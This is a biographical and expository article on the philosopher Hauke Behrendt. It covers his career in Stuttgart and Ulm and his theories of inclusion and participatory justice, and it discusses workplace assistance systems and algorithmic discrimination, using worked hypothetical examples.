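# Hauke Behrendt: career and work on inclusion, digital ethics and AI

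## Education, posts in Stuttgart and collaborators

Hauke Behrendt is a German social philosopher who works on inclusion, discrimination and the ethics of digital technology. He made his career at the University of Stuttgart's Institute of Philosophy, and since autumn 2026 he has led the Digital Ethics unit at the University of Ulm's Humboldt Centre for Philosophy. Much of his writing concerns what people need to take part in social life on equal terms, whether at work, online or in a museum. As part of that work, he examines particular uses of artificial intelligence, such as systems that guide disabled workers through a task and automated profiling that disadvantages members of some groups.

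The University of Münster's profile page *Dr. Hauke Behrendt* lists his fields as applied ethics (including medical ethics and diversity studies) and social and political philosophy. He is also interested in theories of normativity, rationality and practical reason. His work on earlier thinkers concentrates on John Rawls, Jürgen Habermas and political liberalism, the tradition that looks for terms of common life acceptable to citizens who disagree about religion and morality. One of his articles criticises Habermas's proceduralism, roughly the view that norms are valid because of how people arrive at them, for leaving too much undetermined.

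### Training and posts

Behrendt studied philosophy at Humboldt University in Berlin, where his M.A. was one of the two best in the 2011 graduating class. He then wrote a dissertation on justice in working life, *Das Ideal einer inklusiven Arbeitswelt* (The Ideal of an Inclusive World of Work). The examiners graded it summa cum laude, the top mark for a German doctorate, and it was nominated for the Körber Foundation's German Thesis Award.

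Neither his Münster profile nor his Stuttgart publication list gives the university that awarded his doctorate or the name of his supervisor. Both date the doctoral work to 2018, but that is the year of the book, and the examination may have been earlier. The obvious guess is that he took the doctorate in Stuttgart, where he was working by 2017, with Catrin Misselhorn as his supervisor.

Misselhorn held Stuttgart's chair of philosophy of science and technology and directed the Institute of Philosophy. As a research assistant at the chair, Behrendt worked on several externally funded projects in which philosophers and researchers from other disciplines studied the ethical, social and legal aspects of digital technologies. His own list of works up to 2023, the University of Stuttgart's *Publikationen*, includes examples of this work. In 2015 he published a chapter with Markus Funk and Oliver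 Korn on the ethics of assistive technology at workplaces, in a collection edited by Misselhorn. In 2018 he and Misselhorn wrote a chapter with eight others on systems that use projection and depth sensing to support manual work in industry. The two also wrote an article that year on whether smart technology threatens the autonomy of people receiving care.

Misselhorn had left Stuttgart by the winter of 2019/20. The University of Stuttgart's *Kommentiertes Verzeichnis der Lehrveranstaltungen im Fach Philosophie* (2019), the annotated course catalogue for that semester, lists Tim Henning and a stand-in, Nicola Mößner, on its cover. Behrendt stayed and later became Akademischer Rat auf Zeit, a fixed-term post with teaching and research duties that ranks below a professorship. The Science Media Center's entry *Dr. Hauke Behrendt* also lists him as Akademischer Rat in Stuttgart. The institute's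 staff page lists one such post, combined with coordinating Erasmus exchanges, which is presumably his.

He was still teaching there in the summer of 2026. The University of Stuttgart's *Kommentiertes Verzeichnis der Lehrveranstaltungen im Fach Philosophie* (2026) lists two Wednesday seminars under his name and includes him among the staff who may examine final theses. One seminar introduced undergraduates to Rawls's *Political Liberalism* and did not require them to have read Rawls before. The other, for advanced students, covered theories of privacy, from liberal accounts to ones that start from power, and how far they apply when companies and states use AI to evaluate personal information.

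The post in Ulm is newer than that catalogue. The University of Münster reported the appointment on its *News* page, in an undated item that appears among others from around the beginning of October 2026. The item gives no end date for the Stuttgart post, but the change seems to have come between the summer and winter semesters. Profiles that still place him in Stuttgart are out of date.

Münster reported on the appointment because Behrendt is a senior fellow at its Centre for Advanced Study "Access to Cultural Goods in Digital Change". Behrendt (2025) announced the fellowship on Bluesky that October, at the start of the winter semester for which he held it. In December he gave his fellow lecture on access and exclusion in cultural life. He and fellows Annette Gilbert, Thomas Kater and Siegfried Saerberg also planned a conference for March 2026 on how digital change affects the cultural participation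 of people with disabilities.

At the Centre for Inclusion Research Berlin, Behrendt is also spokesperson of a working group that studies inclusion from the perspectives of law and social philosophy. He has organised conferences and lecture series on participatory justice and on statistical discrimination, which means treating individuals according to what is typical of their group.

### Collaborators and books

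His longest working partnership is with Misselhorn. Besides the papers on assistance and care, they edited *Arbeit, Gerechtigkeit und Inklusion* (Work, Justice and Inclusion) in 2017, a volume on equal participation in working life. She now works at the University of Göttingen, whose *Lehrveranstaltungen Wintersemester 2026/27* (2026) lists her as giving the introductory lecture course in theoretical philosophy.

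Behrendt turned from the workplace to data in his work with Wulf Loh. The two edited *Privatsphäre 4.0* (Privacy 4.0), a 2019 collection on how digitalisation changes the private sphere, with Misselhorn and Tobias Matzner, and all four co-wrote the introduction. In 2022 Loh and Behrendt published an article on informed consent and algorithmic discrimination in the *Review of Social Economy*, and that November they published a piece on the same subject on the philosophy blog *praefaktisch*.

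Behrendt and Jakob Steinbrenner edited *Kunst und Moral* (Art and Morality), published by De Gruyter in 2022, which takes the form of a debate about the limits of what is permissible in art. Its subject differs somewhat from that of the books on work and data, but Behrendt returned to art in his later research on access to culture.

In 2024, Behrendt and Joshua Moir edited a special issue on participatory justice for the *Zeitschrift für Rechtsphilosophie*, a journal of legal philosophy. The Berlin working group likewise treats inclusion as a subject for law as much as for philosophy.

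His books, edited volumes and the special issue, in order of date:

| Year | Title | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *Arbeit, Gerechtigkeit und Inklusion* | Edited with Misselhorn |
| 2017 | *An der Wiege des Homo Digitalis* | Popular e-book with Steffen Süpple |
| 2018 | *Das Ideal einer inklusiven Arbeitswelt* | Monograph, from the dissertation |
| 2018 | *New Meaning* | Popular e-book with Markus Turber |
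| 2019 | *Privatsphäre 4.0* | Edited with Loh, Matzner and Misselhorn |
| 2022 | *Kunst und Moral* | Edited with Steinbrenner |
| 2024 | Special issue on participatory justice | Edited with Moir |
| 2025 | *Ethik der Digitalisierung* | Textbook |

The textbook began as a joint project with Tobias Störzinger. In 2023 Behrendt still listed it as a co-authored book under contract, but the Münster profile describes it as Behrendt's own monograph.

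Intuity Media Lab, a Stuttgart firm, published the two e-books. The first, whose title means "At the Cradle of Homo Digitalis", is about shaping the digital transformation, and the second argues for a "realistic idealism" in a programmable world. Behrendt lists both under science communication, separately from his research, and they should not be given the same weight as the monograph as evidence for his philosophical positions. He has written a good deal else for the general public, including a 2019 essay against alarmism about digitalisation in the political monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* and a 2022 piece in the magazine *Der Pragmaticus* on whether people are automating their own jobs away.

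His 2025 journal articles are more theoretical. In one, published in *Social Theory and Practice*, he works out how inclusion relates to integration, the process by which groups of people come to form a stable social order. By 2023 the journal had already asked for revisions. In another, he defends affirmative action as a legitimate means against oppression. A third is about Katharine Jenkins's theory of ontic injustice, the idea that society can wrong people simply by making them members of a certain social kind. Behrendt objects that Jenkins does not explain convincingly when or why membership is a wrong, and he proposes a different model.

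### Participation, inclusion and participatory justice

Three terms recur in nearly all of this work. Participation (*Teilhabe*) means taking part in a social practice, such as paid work, politics or culture, which requires more than being allowed in. Inclusion and exclusion concern the conditions under which people can take part and the ways they are kept out. Behrendt uses participatory justice (*Teilhabegerechtigkeit*) to name the moral ideal that everyone should be able to participate fully and as an equal.

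He set out the groundwork in his chapter of Misselhorn and Behrendt (2017), *Arbeit, Gerechtigkeit und Inklusion*. He complains there that educators and social workers constantly use the word "inclusion" without analysing it, while academic disciplines have each adapted it to their own purposes. To address this, he borrows a distinction that Rawls used for justice. A concept is the core meaning that everyone agrees on, and a conception is a fuller, disputable account of how to apply it. For inclusion, the core is that people are involved in something social. Without a shared core, rival theories of inclusion would be about different things.

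Behrendt treats inclusion and exclusion as opposite poles of participation, with many degrees in between. He argues that neither can be understood without the other, since saying who is included also says something about who is excluded. "Inclusion" can refer to the process by which someone comes to participate more than before, or to the resulting state. The special-education scholar Dieter Gröschke treats inclusion as the means and participation as the end, but Behrendt objects that this captures only the process. Once people participate, he argues, they are included, so neither term ranks above the other.

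The chapter's most precise claim is that inclusion is a relation with four places. Behrendt writes it as

I(S, O, I, R)

which reads: subject S is included in object O by instance I under rule R. (The letter I does double duty, first for the relation of inclusion itself and then for the "instance", whoever or whatever does the including.) He holds this to be a conceptual necessity. Any meaningful statement about inclusion involves all four places, even when speakers leave some of them unsaid because the context makes them obvious. "She's in now" makes sense to people who already know what she was trying to join.

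Suppose a blind woman wants to join a town choir (the example is not Behrendt's). She is the subject, and the choir's singing together is the object. The choirmaster who admits her is the instance, and the rules are that members pass an audition and come to rehearsal on Tuesdays. She passes and is admitted, but the choir uses only printed scores, so she picks up what she can by ear. She is included as a member but participates only partly in what the choir does. Recordings sent out before rehearsal might help her more than being admitted did.

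The third place in the relation, the instance, is the hardest to fill. For example, no particular person admits a newcomer to a neighbourhood's small talk. Behrendt allows each place to stand for a group or a bundle of things, so the neighbours together might count as the instance, but this makes it harder to say who is responsible when somebody is left out.

Behrendt's analysis is not specific to disability. He treats inclusion as a basic feature of all social life and the inclusion of minorities as a special case, unlike researchers on inequality who start from exclusion. He also builds his theory on social practices, the shared and often routine ways of acting by which a group orders its life. He intends this as a middle course between systems theory and rational choice theory. In his view, systems theory describes social structures well but leaves individuals little room to act, while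 rational choice theory relies on the fiction that people are always deliberate and rational. Practices exist before a person joins them, but they last only as long as people keep carrying them out. The members of the choir can therefore change how they rehearse.

On the question of who ought to be included, Behrendt rejects the view that equal participation requires opening every practice to everyone. In *Das Problem kultureller Gerechtigkeit* (The Problem of Cultural Justice), an essay that the University of Münster published in its *Access Points* series in autumn 2026, he considers restrictions that define a practice, restrictions based on competence, and restrictions that arise from material and social circumstances. He assesses them by their justification and their effects. He also gives weight to communities' claim to run their own cultural life, but does not treat it as decisive in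 every case.

In the choir, the requirement that members sing is part of the practice itself, and the audition tests competence. Both can probably be defended. The printed scores are a material barrier, which is hard to justify if it keeps a capable singer from taking full part when a recording would do.

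## Inclusion at work: assistance systems and the 2018 book

Behrendt has studied paid work more than any other practice. He came to it through motionEAP, a project on systems that recognise a worker's movements and project guidance into the workspace. The German economics ministry funded it from 2013 to 2016. As Misselhorn and Behrendt explain in the introduction to their 2017 volume, the Stuttgart philosophers studied the ethics of these systems, especially what such technology could do for people with disabilities.

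### A guided workbench

In *Ethical Implications Regarding Assistive Technology at Workplaces*, Behrendt, Funk and Korn (2015) set out a technical concept for a workplace assistance system, with eight functions it should have in order to serve its purpose. They then ask why anyone should use it, and by what means. They answer that the technology is good to the extent that it ensures social inclusion, and they consider four normative domains in which its worth might lie. They add two requirements for any good workplace: a restraint on exploitation and a duty of care.

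The qualifier "to the extent that" means that, on this view, speed alone does not make the technology good, though a firm may install the system because it makes assembly faster. The partners in motionEAP pursued both efficiency and assistance from the start.

In a hypothetical example that is not from the chapter, a woman with an intellectual disability assembles door hinges and loses her place when a job has more than a few steps. A camera above the bench follows her hands. A projector lights up the bin that holds the next part, then shows where the part goes. The next step appears only after the camera has registered the previous one. If she picks up the wrong screw, the light turns red. She can now assemble a nine-part hinge, a job her employer used to give to other people.

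By the chapter's main test, the station is good because it makes a job available to her. The two requirements concern how the firm then treats her. The camera also records how long each hinge takes. If the firm uses those times to keep raising her quota without raising her pay, it presumably violates the restraint on exploitation, even though she is still just as included. The duty of care would cover strain and fatigue, and perhaps her abilities too. Behrendt and his co-authors mention the idea that the brain keeps the connections it uses and loses the rest. Work exercises abilities that would fade if she were idle, but a station that dictates every movement may not exercise many of them.

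Behrendt (2019) wrote that studies at the University of Stuttgart had found benefits for both employers and disabled workers, and that people with the most severe intellectual disabilities had gained considerably from an assembly system. He gave no figures, and the studies came from his own university, which had taken part in the project. In the field study *Teilnahme an Arbeit durch technische Assistenz*, his occasional co-author Liane Bächler (2020) examined technical assistance for people with intellectual disabilities and high support needs, and considered what it could mean for the development of sheltered workshops. These workshops employ people who cannot, or cannot yet, work on the general labour market, and they depend largely on assembly jobs. A projector could therefore improve someone's assembly work in a workshop without bringing her any closer to a job in an ordinary firm.

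### Three conditions of inclusion

Two years after the chapter with Funk and Korn, Behrendt gave a fuller account of inclusion in his own contribution to Misselhorn and Behrendt. He starts from roles. A practice such as running an assembly line offers several roles (fitter, apprentice, shift leader), each with rights, duties and responsibilities. On his account, a person is included when they have access to such a role and the others treat them accordingly. He describes the rules that assign roles with a formula from the philosopher John Searle, "X counts as Y in context C". For example, whoever meets certain conditions counts as a fitter in a particular factory.

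Behrendt also uses roles to explain the "instance" in his four-place relation, the party that does the including. He identifies it with the community of participants. Each participant may judge, by the rules of the practice, whether another holds a role rightly, and the rest have reason to accept that judgement. In the factory, the other fitters therefore have a say as well as the personnel department.

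On his definition, a competent person is effectively included in a practice if and only if three conditions hold:

- **Formal inclusion:** the rules of the practice leave at least one role open to her.
- **Informal inclusion:** the people she deals with really do treat her as holding that role.
- **Structural inclusion:** no barrier in the make-up of the practice systematically keeps her from it.

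If one condition fails, he calls the inclusion defective. Each condition can fail alone. Suppose the factory reserves fitters' posts for people who have completed an apprenticeship, and the hinge assembler has not. She has helped on the line for a year, her colleagues treat her as a fitter and the projector guides her well. She lacks only formal inclusion, because she has no post and no claim to a fitter's wage.

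If she gets the post and keeps the projector, but the foreman gives every order to someone else because he does not trust her, the exclusion is informal. The rules allow her to do the work and the bench suits her, but she still spends the shift sorting screws. The exclusion is structural if she has the post and her colleagues' respect but cannot follow the assembly instructions because they come on a dense printed sheet. Behrendt remarks that barriers often arise simply because people design things for the average participant. He also counts an obstacle as a barrier if it makes taking part disproportionately hard.

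An assistance system mainly helps with the printed sheet. It does not change the apprenticeship rule, and it might even confirm the foreman's opinion if he concludes that the projector is doing the work. The 2015 chapter requires the technology to ensure inclusion, but it can do so only where the rules and the colleagues already allow it.

Behrendt's 2017 subtitle calls for a "three-dimensional" concept of inclusion. By dimensions he means three kinds of inquiry. Social scientists describe who is included, ethicists ask what is good about inclusion, and participants in politics ask how to change it. Formal, informal and structural inclusion all belong to the first, descriptive dimension.

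A person is fully included in a practice if they have effective access to all of its roles, and partially included if they have access to only some. The assembler who can work as a fitter but could never become shift leader is partially included, as most people are in most practices.

### Who counts, and what inclusion is worth

The most delicate point of the definition is that it applies only to "competent" actors. Behrendt requires that a person be able to acquire the understanding and practical skills a role calls for. This potential can vary, but it must not fall below a certain threshold. He does not specify the threshold or settle whether a person may reach it with technical help.

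Whether aided abilities count matters a great deal for people with high support needs. If only unaided abilities count, the theory excludes some of them before anyone has looked for barriers. If aided abilities count, the threshold moves as the technology improves, so a person who was not a possible fitter in 2010 may be one in 2020. Behrendt's 2019 remarks about people with the most severe intellectual disabilities fit better with counting aided abilities, which also seems the more defensible reading.

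Behrendt argues that inclusion gets its value from the practice people are included in, so it is not good in itself. He uses an example from the philosopher William Frankena, in which a ruler boils all his subjects in oil and then gets into the oil himself. Including everyone does not make this any better, and the ruler would have done less wrong by boiling only some of his subjects. Exclusion is therefore sometimes right, and Behrendt's own example is keeping children out of paid work.

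Behrendt already argues against opening everything to everyone in his 2017 chapter. Marx and Engels imagined a communist society in which a person could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and criticise after dinner. Behrendt replies that this is not even desirable in a society with a division of labour. Positions remain scarce, and people will make competing claims to them. Everyone can still demand equal respect, which means that a rule of access must be justifiable to the people it affects, including those it excludes. Unequal access may be permissible if it improves everyone's situation in the long run.

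It can be hard to tell whether a rule meets this standard. An orchestra may turn away someone who plays no instrument, since it exists to play music. But Behrendt agrees with the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi that people often disagree about what a practice is for, and therefore about which abilities it needs. New technology makes such disputes more likely. Before the projector arrived, a fitter had to remember the order of nine parts. Once the projector shows the order, a firm needs some other reason to keep testing applicants' memory for it.

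In such a case, Behrendt distinguishes two kinds of policy. One helps people meet the existing rules, for instance by putting the assembler through an apprenticeship. The other changes the rules, for instance by no longer requiring the certificate. He prefers the first where the rules are justified and the second where they are not, and he thinks some cases need both. He recommends accessible design to counter structural barriers, but admits that people's needs differ so much that one cannot always tell in advance whether a practice is free of barriers.

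### *Das Ideal einer inklusiven Arbeitswelt*

The 2018 book, which came out of Behrendt's prize-nominated dissertation, is subtitled *Teilhabegerechtigkeit im Zeitalter der Digitalisierung* (Participatory Justice in the Age of Digitalisation). A year later he described its ideal as a world of work in which everyone finds a just livelihood, and added that digital technology could bring that world closer if used properly. The argument for this ideal combines moral claims with claims about present-day society.

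The moral part appears in an article of the same year. In *Teilhabegerechtigkeit und das Ideal einer inklusiven Gesellschaft* (2018), Behrendt sets out to clarify the normative foundations of the ideal of inclusion. He treats the full and equal participation of all citizens as a central demand of social justice. He sees this as continuing older debates about justice while adding a new point of view. (The emphasis on equal standing brings him close to relational egalitarianism, the view that justice is first about people relating to one another as equals.)

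People take part in society as neighbours, voters and members of choirs, as well as through paid work. Misselhorn and Behrendt explain in their introduction that they start with work because belonging and recognition in today's society come largely through the role of earner. German social law also names participation in working life as a goal, and the UN disability convention has been binding in Germany since 2009. Its Article 27 recognises the right of disabled people to earn a living by work they have freely chosen or accepted, in a labour market open to them. UN reviewers concluded in 2015 that Germany was still a long way from securing this right.

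The ideal of an inclusive world of work therefore rests partly on the fact that paid work is the main source of social standing in present societies. This fits Behrendt's view that inclusion gets its value from particular practices. If paid work lost that role, perhaps because machines did most of it, there would be less reason to insist on a job for everyone, even if the demand for equal participation in society remained just as strong.

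### Good work, and doubts from within the 2017 volume

The two editors write that the aim must be just participation in a just world of work, a condition that already came up in the hinge example. Most of the chapters in *Arbeit, Gerechtigkeit und Inklusion* come from a workshop and lecture series in Stuttgart in the winter of 2015/16. The contributors include philosophers, sociologists, a legal scholar and Gerd Weimer, Baden-Württemberg's commissioner for disabled people until 2016.

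Several of them discuss what makes work worth having. Misselhorn argues that paid employment is a basic part of a good life for people with and without disabilities, but that some jobs are too alienated to contribute to one. She asks whether a job in an ordinary firm is always better for a disabled person than one in a sheltered workshop. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog point to goods of work other than money, such as getting better at something, contributing to society and gaining recognition, and they want these distributed justly too. The hinge assembler may gain a wage and her colleagues' recognition from the projector but have little chance to improve at her trade.

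Others doubt the project itself. Miklas Schulz, who writes on technical aids for disabled people, argues that official efforts at inclusion produce exclusions of their own. He thinks the state cannot remove these by acting differently, because they are part of how it acts. Martin Kronauer, a sociologist of exclusion, thinks that work, justice and inclusion can be reconciled only in part, and that even this is always at risk, because dependent wage labour leads almost inevitably to injustice and exclusion. Oskar Negt goes further and says that the split between people in work and people shut out of it will end only when capitalist civilisation ends.

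Kronauer's objection is the most damaging to Behrendt's ideal. A projector at a workbench may get one woman a job, but if the labour market always excludes some people, someone else may be excluded in her place. In that case, better workbenches would not change the number of people excluded.

The editors reply briefly to Negt that everything depends on whether anyone can convincingly argue that capitalist working societies contradict themselves. Behrendt replies, also briefly, to the research on inequality, whose representatives include Kronauer, at the end of his own chapter in Misselhorn and Behrendt. He judges that research's concept of inclusion inadequate for describing social facts, but leaves the argument for another occasion. Even if he is right about the concept, Kronauer could restate his point in Behrendt's terms, as a claim that wage labour will always leave some people without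 effective access to any role in it.

### Care and autonomy

In 2018 Behrendt and Misselhorn addressed a related problem outside the factory, in an article on whether smart technology in care threatens autonomy. The subtitle listed by the University of Stuttgart describes the article as an outline of a technology-supported model of rational self-determination, so the two treat technology as a possible support for autonomy as well as a danger to it.

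A man with early dementia who wants to keep taking his evening walk illustrates the difference (again, the example is not theirs). A device that reminds him of the way home helps him do what he has decided to do. A door that his daughter has programmed to lock at dusk puts her decision in place of his, though both may keep him safe. Similarly, the workbench can help a woman do a job she has chosen or hold her to a pace that somebody else has set.

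### Views on automation and jobs

Behrendt brought these ideas to a wider public in April 2019, in his essay against alarmism in *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*. He was replying to the communication scholar Fred Turner, who had described in the previous issue how a vision of digital liberation turned into authoritarian oppression. Behrendt concedes much of this, writing that governments and large companies have taken over the internet for their own purposes and that a few platforms have displaced its early variety. But he blames convenience, greed and hunger for power rather than technology, because in his view only people set ends.

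This is in tension with his own theory of barriers, which holds that the physical design of a practice can by itself exclude someone, even when no one has bad intentions. The printed instruction sheet excludes the assembler even if everyone in the factory wishes her well. Behrendt grants in the essay that technology creates specific ways to put bad values into effect, but his 2017 theory implies something stronger, that designers can do harm even when their values are decent.

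Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made a much-discussed forecast at Oxford in 2013. As Behrendt reports it, automation could take over about half of all jobs. He calls the worry justified but thinks people overlook the possible benefits. In his view, industrial machines mostly simplified human labour or, better still, replaced it, whereas the newest digital technologies increasingly divide the work between human and machine. People with no job or only a precarious one could benefit most from this.

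He returned to the topic in *Der Pragmaticus* on 25 October 2022. In January 2023 he lectured at the University of Düsseldorf on participatory justice in working life and "the opportunities of digitalisation". Both magazine pieces predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. His 2019 remarks on dividing work between human and machine drew on systems that guide a person's hands, so one should not read them as a forecast about software that can do a large part of an office job by itself.

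The German Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) shares much of Behrendt's optimism. Its *Inclusion and Technology* describes AI as especially promising for supporting disabled people at work, with visual aids and live sign-language translation as examples. But the institute also names risks that complicate this optimism even for manual work. They include discrimination against disabled applicants and the loss of jobs that suit people with cognitive limitations.

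The hinge assembler has such a job. To guide her, the firm has divided the work into nine steps and trained a camera to recognise each one. This is also much of what it would need to give the work to a robot. Behrendt claimed in 2019 that technology need not make people superfluous, but that could be true even if a firm bought the robot as soon as it cost less than her wage.

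## Discrimination, consent and privacy in data-based decisions

If the firm replaces the hinge assembler with a robot because the robot costs less, few people would call this discrimination. They would if the firm dismissed her because it wanted no disabled people on the line. She loses her job either way, so the difference seems to be that in the second case the firm acts on her membership of a group. In *Diskriminierung und das Kriterium der Gruppenzugehörigkeit* (Discrimination and the Criterion of Group Membership), published in the *Zeitschrift für Praktische Philosophie* in 2020, Behrendt examined whether discrimination must have this feature.

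### Discrimination and group membership

On the usual view, discrimination must be based on membership in a group, and only certain groups count. The 2018 entry on discrimination in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's condition that the group must be "socially salient", meaning that it matters to how people deal with one another in many different settings. Groups based on race, religion and gender meet this condition in any modern society, while people who like the same food usually do not.

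Behrendt also appears to define discrimination partly by its connection to a group. According to the University of Stuttgart's list of his works, his summary of the article appeared on *praefaktisch* on 24 July 2020 under the title *Gruppenbezogene Benachteiligung* (Group-Related Disadvantage). His later work on algorithms also concerns how automated decisions affect groups that are already worse off.

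One reason for such a tie is that it separates discrimination from other kinds of unfairness. A manager who turns down an applicant because he dislikes her green shoes treats her badly, but the next manager will probably not care about her shoes. If he turns her down because she is a woman, she may well meet the same refusal from other employers, landlords and banks. This difference matters a great deal for a theory of participation like Behrendt's, because the second kind of refusal can keep her out of one practice after another.

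Thomsen (2013), in *But Some Groups Are More Equal Than Others*, rejects the restriction to particular groups as morally arbitrary. Thomsen points out in the paper's 2011 draft that anyone who treats people differently sorts them somehow, so even the manager has a group in mind, people in green shoes. The claim that only some groups count needs a defence, and Thomsen considers two kinds. The first holds that certain groups matter in themselves, and ultimately depends on luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be worse off through sheer bad luck. The second holds that the context decides which groups matter, and depends on how bad the outcomes are. Thomsen finds neither convincing. Bad luck and bad outcomes also befall people outside the familiar groups. An applicant does not choose a grating voice, for example, but it may keep him out of work for years.

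Behrendt could reply as he does in his work on inclusion, where he separates the question of what inclusion is from the question of what is good about it. "Discrimination" would then name a recurring social pattern, without implying that every case within the pattern is worse than every case outside it. But he would still need to explain what makes discrimination wrong. Oliva Córdoba (2020), in *Diskriminierung und Verwerflichkeit*, the article printed directly after Behrendt's, writes that even after twenty-five years of growing research it is hard to say what discrimination is and why it is reprehensible.

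Automated profiling poses a further problem for the idea of salient groups. An insurer's software may find that people who fill up their cars late on Sundays make more claims, and the insurer may then charge them more. Nobody thinks of these people as a group, and they do not know one another. On the usual view, they may have a complaint about unfairness but not about discrimination. In *Discrimination Without Traits*, Popescu-Sarry (2023) looks for an account that does not start from a list of traits such as race or gender. A newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry begins with a generic definition and notes that philosophers disagree about how to fill it in. If Behrendt keeps the group criterion, he has to say either that these customers become a group once firms treat them as one, or that they have a different kind of complaint.

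### How giving away data can lead to discrimination

In *Informed consent and algorithmic discrimination*, Behrendt and Loh (2022) examine the forms and sources of algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when automated profiling or decisions wrongfully disadvantage members of a group. They focus especially on how it relates to the apparently voluntary sharing or selling of personal data.

Two of the best-known sources of discrimination lie in the software itself. One is learning from past decisions, which Niekrenz (2024) describes in writing about the law. If firms rarely gave management posts to women, a system trained on their records will learn to do the same, on a far larger scale than any single personnel manager could. The other is a deliberate rule. For example, a company might check new customers' first names against a list of common foreign ones and send every match to a fraud check.

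A rule can also do harm without mentioning any group. Niekrenz cites a decision of 31 December 2020 in which a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery firm Deliveroo. The firm had ranked riders lower for missing booked shifts whatever the reason, including illness or a strike. In Behrendt's terms, this ranking rule is a structural barrier, like the assembler's printed instruction sheet.

Behrendt and Loh argue that discrimination can also begin before any software makes a decision, in the way companies obtain the data. Members of vulnerable groups, they argue, are often more likely to give their data away, and Behrendt and Loh doubt that they do so voluntarily. If collecting the data makes an existing disadvantage worse, the collection itself counts as morally wrong discrimination. The data then expose the same people to further discrimination, because companies can profile them in more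 detail.

The central wrong in this argument is what the American legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls compounding injustice. Hellman had earlier written about insurers that treated women with violent partners as bad risks. The insurers may have had correct figures, but they further disadvantaged these women because of what somebody else had done to them. For Behrendt and Loh, the advantage of this idea is that it allows an accurate prediction to count as discriminatory. It also partly answers Thomsen, since a group with a history of injustice differs morally from people in green shoes.

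### A worked case: the insurance discount

Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let them monitor their driving, and some health and life insurers offer them to customers who wear a fitness tracker. The following invented case leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

An insurer has ten customers. Five drive carefully and cause €400 of damage each in an average year, and the other five cause €800 each. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so everybody pays €600. It then offers a tracking box, and anyone whose box shows careful driving pays only €400. Four of the careful drivers accept. The six customers without a box together cause €4,400 of damage, so each must pay about €733.

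One of those six is a careful driver, a solicitor who does not want her insurer to know where she goes. Her premium has risen by €133, although she drives as she always did and has told the insurer nothing. Before the offer, an untracked customer was as likely to be careful as careless. Now five out of six untracked customers are careless, so her refusal counts as evidence that she is careless too.

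The solicitor can afford to pay €333 a year more than the careful drivers who accepted the box. An office cleaner who drives just as carefully can't afford the extra, so she accepts it. The box records that she drives home at four in the morning, and the insurer's model rates night driving as high-risk, so her premium rises to €650 at the next renewal. That is more than she paid before there was any discount but less than she would pay without the box, so it makes sense for her to keep it. If most night cleaners in her town are migrant women, the surcharge falls mainly on migrant women, even though the model has no field for sex or origin.

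The case shows that a choice can be sensible and still not very free. In a 2019 article on inclusion, listed on PhilArchive, Behrendt asked what it means for a person to "have the opportunity" to take up a social position. The same question applies to refusing. The cleaner and the solicitor have the same formal opportunity to refuse, but only the solicitor can do so without going short of something else.

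It also shows where the argument depends on facts. Behrendt and Loh claim that profiling burdens vulnerable groups in many cases, not all. A poor but careful driver who works by day gains €200 from the box, because before the offer she was paying for other people's accidents. BEUC (2020), the European consumers' organisation, likewise accepts that some customers could benefit from personalised insurance, but warns of new vulnerabilities and of people losing access to cover. Vulnerable people who have reason to fear surveillance, such as migrants with insecure residence status, may avoid the box. They would then keep their data but pay the higher premium, which is also a burden, though not quite the one Behrendt and Loh emphasise.

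Whether the cleaner's surcharge is wrong, and not just hard on her, depends on one's theory. Behrendt and Loh would ask why she works at night. If the reason is that employers have long kept people like her out of better jobs, the surcharge compounds that injustice. By this test, almost any price increase could be wrong, because almost any increase hits people whom somebody has already wronged. The test therefore needs some limit on which effects a firm must answer for.

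Two newer theories offer other tests. Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, explain the wrong common to cases of discrimination as bias, a kind of normative mistake. On their view, a critic of the surcharge would have to show what standard the insurer's model departs from, which is difficult if night driving really is more dangerous. Dorfman and Dagan (2025), in *The Powers of Discrimination*, locate the wrong in relation to the purpose of the particular social practice rather than in harm. The surcharge is suspect if insurance exists to spread the cost of misfortune, but it may be fine if insurance exists to charge people for the risk they bring. Behrendt reasons in much the same way about rules of access.

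### Whether better consent rules would be enough

An obvious reply to Behrendt and Loh is that the law should improve consent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed. Insurers could explain the box in plain words, say what they infer from night driving and let customers withdraw at any time.

This would help people who do not know what they are agreeing to. It would do little for the cleaner, who may understand the terms and still need the money. A study published by BEUC (2021) questions whether information and consent under the GDPR can work in practice, given the structural imbalance between companies and consumers. The insurer may not need the cleaner's consent, because a provider can try to justify the tracking as necessary for performing the contract, as the law firm Bristows' *Usage-Based Insurance* (2021)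 explains. Stricter consent rules would then not apply to the tracking.

Under a stricter rule, consent would not count as free if refusing costs money. The rule would protect the cleaner by forbidding the discount, so it would limit what insurers may charge for. Clubbs Coldron (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about implants and body sensors in *Reassessing consumer law and policy in a society of cyborgs*, arguing that the law must prohibit some practices as well as improve transparency and consent.

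The solicitor's position is an even clearer problem for the reply. She never consented to anything, and her premium rose because four other people did. Rules on her own consent, however good, do not cover the effects of other people's consent. Better rules would not fully solve the problem, but they would still be worth having, especially a ban on reusing driving data for other purposes, which would block the last step of Behrendt and Loh's argument.

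The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) complicates the focus on vulnerable groups, because it concludes that most consumers, if not all, may be vulnerable in digital markets. The solicitor is vulnerable in a way, but she loses €133 and keeps her privacy, while the cleaner loses her privacy and then pays more because of what the box has recorded. Behrendt and Loh's argument depends on this difference, which can exist even if most consumers are vulnerable.

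### *Privatsphäre 4.0*

If the solicitor's silence means something different once her neighbours have disclosed their data, she can no longer look after her privacy by herself. Behrendt and his three co-editors had devoted the 2019 volume to such changes, which they called a *Neuverortung* (relocation) of the private. In their introduction, they ask who or what is driving this relocation, whether it is necessary or at least sensible, and what is at stake.

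They start from the equation of freedom and privacy, which the description on PhilArchive calls established. In German philosophy this idea owes much to Beate Rössler, who argued in 2001 that people value privacy because control over access to their homes, decisions and personal information lets them live autonomously. On that view, the solicitor has the privacy she needs, since she controls what the insurer learns about her.

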